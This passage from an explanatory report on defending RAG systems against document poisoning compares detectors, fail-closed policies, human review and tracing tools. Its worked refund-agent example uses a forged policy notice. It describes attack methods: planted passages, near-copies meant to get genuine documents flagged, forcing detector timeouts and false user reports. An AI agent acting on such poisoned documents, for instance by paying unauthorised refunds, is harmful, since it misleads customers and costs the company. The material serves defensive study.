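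Lowering a document's rank works best when there are many other sources on the subject. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* describes retrieving more documents than the prompt will include and moving the suspicious ones below the cutoff. If the system retrieves 20 and uses five, a suspicious page is normally left out. But if the corpus has only three other pages on the subject, the suspicious one still reaches the model.

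Passing a flagged document to the model with a warning can backfire. Dahal and Xiong told Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage per question, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The instruction did not identify the suspicious passage. A current model might do better with a specific warning, but a company should test this first. The company can also warn the user that the answer relies on an unverified page.

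Stopping the action is the safest response when a mistake is hard to undo. The refund agent can still quote a flagged page to a customer while a person decides whether to pay the refund.

### The order and cost of the checks

Hash and signature checks should come first because they are fast and need no threshold. In the Raspberry Pi test described earlier, they took about 4 milliseconds for 950 passages. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym published times for slower checks, measured on one desktop processor with ten retrieved documents per question. The false-positive rates are averages over their four corpora.

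| Check | Time per question | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.4 ms | 10.3% |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG's clustering | 125 ms | 24.4% |
| RAGuard | 487 ms | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 503 ms | 0.3% |
| Contradiction check | 7,258 ms | 42.0% |

The slowest check, which looks for contradictions between documents and keeps the largest group that agrees, was also one of the least accurate. It missed between 79% and 100% of PoisonedRAG's planted documents, depending on the corpus. One likely reason is that the planted documents agree with each other, so they can form the largest group.

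Suppose an insider signs a notice that raises the refund limit to $520, and a customer then asks for a $400 refund. The agent retrieves the notice and nine other chunks, including the signed policy that sets the limit at $250.

1. The hash and signature checks pass, because the insider used a genuine key. If they had failed, the system would have withheld the notice without running any slower checks.
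2. DRS flags the notice after 0.4 milliseconds. Since it also flags about a tenth of harmless documents, this is a reason to look further but not to block.
3. RAGDefender takes 19 milliseconds and keeps the notice, which has no near-copies.
4. Perplexity takes 503 milliseconds and finds nothing, because the notice is ordinary prose.
5. The contradiction check takes about 7.3 seconds and, in this example, finds that the two documents give different limits. It cannot tell which is right.

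After about 7.8 seconds, the agent has two validly signed documents that conflict. It tells the customer that the refund needs approval and sends both documents to the head of customer service, who has never heard of the notice. The company then blocks the notice, revokes the insider's key and reviews everything else signed with that key. Comparing the figures in the two documents directly, as RAGShield does, could have found the conflict in about 8 milliseconds.

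Running the whole sequence of checks for each of 50 searches would take an agent about six and a half minutes. If it ran perplexity and the contradiction check only for the 5% of questions where a faster check raised a flag, the average would fall to about 0.4 seconds per search. The slow checks could then confirm or clear a flag, but they would not catch poisoned documents that the faster checks had missed. The system can instead compute perplexity once, when it ingests each document.

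Mohanty and colleagues argue for checks at several stages because an attacker facing a single check has to beat only that one. But false alarms add up. If three independent checks each flag 5% of harmless documents and any flag blocks the document, the system loses about 14% of harmless documents. It is therefore better to block a document for a failed signature alone, but to run another check after a single high score.

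Another approach is to have the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combine the answers, which avoids judging the documents. Choudhary and colleagues point out that with *k* passages this takes *k* times as much computation. It also fails when the answer requires several passages, such as a refund rule in one chunk and its gift-card exception in another.

### What the user gets when an attack is prevented

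In the PoisonedRAG test described earlier, TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84 of 100 questions. The user then gets a refusal or an answer based only on the model's training, and most tests would count either outcome as a prevented attack.

In this test, genuine passages ranked just below the five that TrustRAG received, and when it received all ten passages, it kept most of the genuine ones. A system that blocks most of its results should therefore check lower-ranked results before giving up.

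Dahal and Xiong studied what happens to the answers. For each of 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions, they saved four answers from the same model:

| | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| Poisoned documents | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |

Comparing answers 3 and 4 shows which attacks the defence prevented and whether it ever introduced the attacker's answer. Comparing answers 1 and 2 shows the defence's effect when there is no attack.

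Dahal and Xiong tested their adaptation of TrustRAG on HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question. The defence removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies, but that answer appeared in 20 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

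They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. RobustRAG here refers to their adaptation of a defence that answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords.

| Poisoned questions | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted passage | 35% | 34% | 11% |
| HotpotQA, five planted passages | 77% | 58% | 9% |
| Natural Questions, one planted passage | 42% | 20% | 7% |
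| Natural Questions, five planted passages | 59% | 47% | 2% |

By this measure TrustRAG is clearly the best of the three, although the judge was unsure about a further 6% to 25% of replies in each test.

A reply that does not endorse the attacker's answer can still be wrong. One question was which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship. The correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's was Pongal, but the model answered "Govatsa Dwadashi". This would count as a failed attack when calculating the attack success rate.

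Dahal and Xiong could not establish whether TrustRAG keeps answers correct when there is no attack. They tested it on 200 clean questions from each of two sets, but the judge could not decide whether the reply was right for 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of the others. Without a defence, those counts were 80 and 66. TrustRAG's replies were often long, with a median of about 170 words, which may have made them harder to grade. A company testing a filter should count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, both with and without an attack.

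### Attacks that exploit blocking

Attackers sometimes want a system to refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested four poisoning attacks designed to cause this. On Natural Questions, the attacks succeeded for 85% to 99% of the targeted questions, with no filter involved.

A filter gives attackers another way to cause refusals. Kumar and Sahaym note that an attacker may want to get genuine documents blocked or honest sources distrusted. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes an earlier form of this attack, in which attackers exploit false positives in a model's safety filter to block legitimate users' requests. An attacker could do the same to a corpus by planting near-copies of the refund policy so that CleanBase flags the original, as described earlier.

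A rule to hold any documents that contradict each other is just as easy to abuse, because anyone who could publish a page with a $520 limit could put the real policy on hold. To prevent this, an unsigned document should never cause a signed one to be held.

Wrong verdicts can also damage the reputation of a source. Kumar and Sahaym modelled a trust rating that changes each time a reviewer labels one of the source's documents harmless or poisoned. In their default settings, evidence of poisoning fades four times more slowly than evidence of honesty. If π is the share of documents the system expects to be poisoned, it rates a source as worse than average once reviewers label more than this share of its documents poisoned:

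π ÷ (4 − 3π)

When π is 5%, the limit is 1.3%, so an honest source would lose its standing if reviewers wrongly condemned two of every 100 of its documents. If both kinds of evidence faded at the same speed, the limit would be 5%. Evidence against a source fades slowly to stop attackers from quickly rebuilding a good reputation, but this makes recovery equally slow for honest sources.

### When a check cannot run

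If a detector crashes or takes too long, or the list of valid keys is unavailable, a system that fails open uses the document anyway, and one that fails closed withholds it.

When a document has no score, the best estimate of the chance that it is poisoned is the prevalence. If the prevalence is 0.1%, it is below the thresholds worked out earlier for both the help page (50%) and the payment agent (about 0.5%), so under the cost rule both should fail open.

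But this assumes failures happen by chance. If an attacker can make the detector time out, for example with an extremely long document, poisoned documents will be much more common among the unchecked documents than in the rest of the corpus. The payment agent should therefore fail closed, but only for payments. It can keep answering questions and pass refund requests to staff.

The help desk can fail open on anomaly scores and tell the customer that it has not verified the answer, because a missing answer there does about as much harm as a wrong one. This choice should rarely arise with signature checks, since the retrieval server can keep its own copy of the public keys. That copy needs regular updates, or the server will keep accepting keys that the company has revoked.

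The joint guidance of May 2025 recommends aborting a training run after a failed check. Aborting is harder when a customer is waiting, so a help desk needs a fallback, such as a cached copy of the signed policy or a member of staff.

### How well people review flags

Sending a document to a person helps only if the person decides correctly. Kumar and Sahaym simulated their reviewers using the correct labels, so their work does not show how well real reviewers would perform. Evidence from other fields is discouraging. Axelsson described how people lose trust in alarms that are often false, and in visual searches such as baggage screening, people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones.

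When most flags are false, reviewers who make few mistakes can still delete more harmless documents than poisoned ones. Suppose they check CleanBase's 48,240 false alarms and 452 correct flags from the earlier example, and they misjudge 2% of the harmless documents and miss 10% of the poisoned ones. They would delete 965 harmless documents and 407 poisoned ones, so about 70% of the deletions would be mistakes.

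If two people had to agree on each deletion and their errors were independent, they would delete only about 19 harmless documents, but also only 366 of the poisoned ones. The review would take twice as much work. Keeping deleted documents in quarantine makes mistaken deletions reversible, and a company can measure how well its reviewers catch poisoned documents by secretly adding known ones to their queue.

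### Tracing a bad answer to its document

Some poisoned documents will pass every check and be discovered only when a user complains. Two programs trace a wrong answer back to the documents that caused it. Both start from a user's report, which can be sent through the feedback button in products such as ChatGPT.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which retrieves the top documents for a question that was answered wrongly and asks a language model whether each one led to the error. The model has to ignore its own knowledge of the subject. RAGForensics sets aside the documents the model flags and searches again until it has as many unflagged documents as the system normally retrieves. This also uncovers planted documents that ranked too low to reach the original prompt.

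RAGOrigin, the program in *Who Taught the Lie?*, uses scores instead:

1. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and divides it into groups of, for example, five documents.
2. It has the model answer from each group in turn, and stops when half the groups tried so far do not reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two do not, it stops with 20 documents.
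3. It gives each document three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading it.
4. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and uses *k*-means to split the documents into two groups. It blames the group with the higher average.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks and seven datasets and reported high accuracy. But Kumar and Sahaym found that all 500 poisoned texts they examined from these tests contained the exact question, while none of the 9,500 clean texts did. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure how closely a document fits the question, so the tests probably made tracing too easy. The RAGForensics tests also used poisoned texts that contained the question.

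RAGOrigin also depends on honest user reports. If an attacker reports the correct $250 limit as wrong, RAGOrigin could flag the genuine policy, because that document is most responsible for the answer. Because it relies on *k*-means, it will flag something even if every document is genuine. A company should therefore have someone review the flagged documents and never delete them automatically.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact poisoned passage within a document. The company could then remove one false sentence from a long manual and keep the rest. The edit changes the manual's hash, so the owner has to sign the corrected version.

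Tracing is easier if the system logs the hash of every chunk it puts in a prompt, because investigators can then look up which chunks the model received for the disputed answer. Kumar and Sahaym's program also records each document's score, the threshold and the action taken.

Vector stores provide little of this automatically. Of the seven stores in Wanger's survey, Pinecone and Weaviate log access by default, Qdrant and Milvus offer it as an option, and Chroma does not offer it. None keeps a tamper-evident record of changes to stored vectors. Xu and colleagues call for more work on monitoring and repairing the corpus.

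Once the company knows that the $520 notice is false, it can also search the same log for the notice's hash to find every customer who received the wrong limit and every refund the agent paid because of it.
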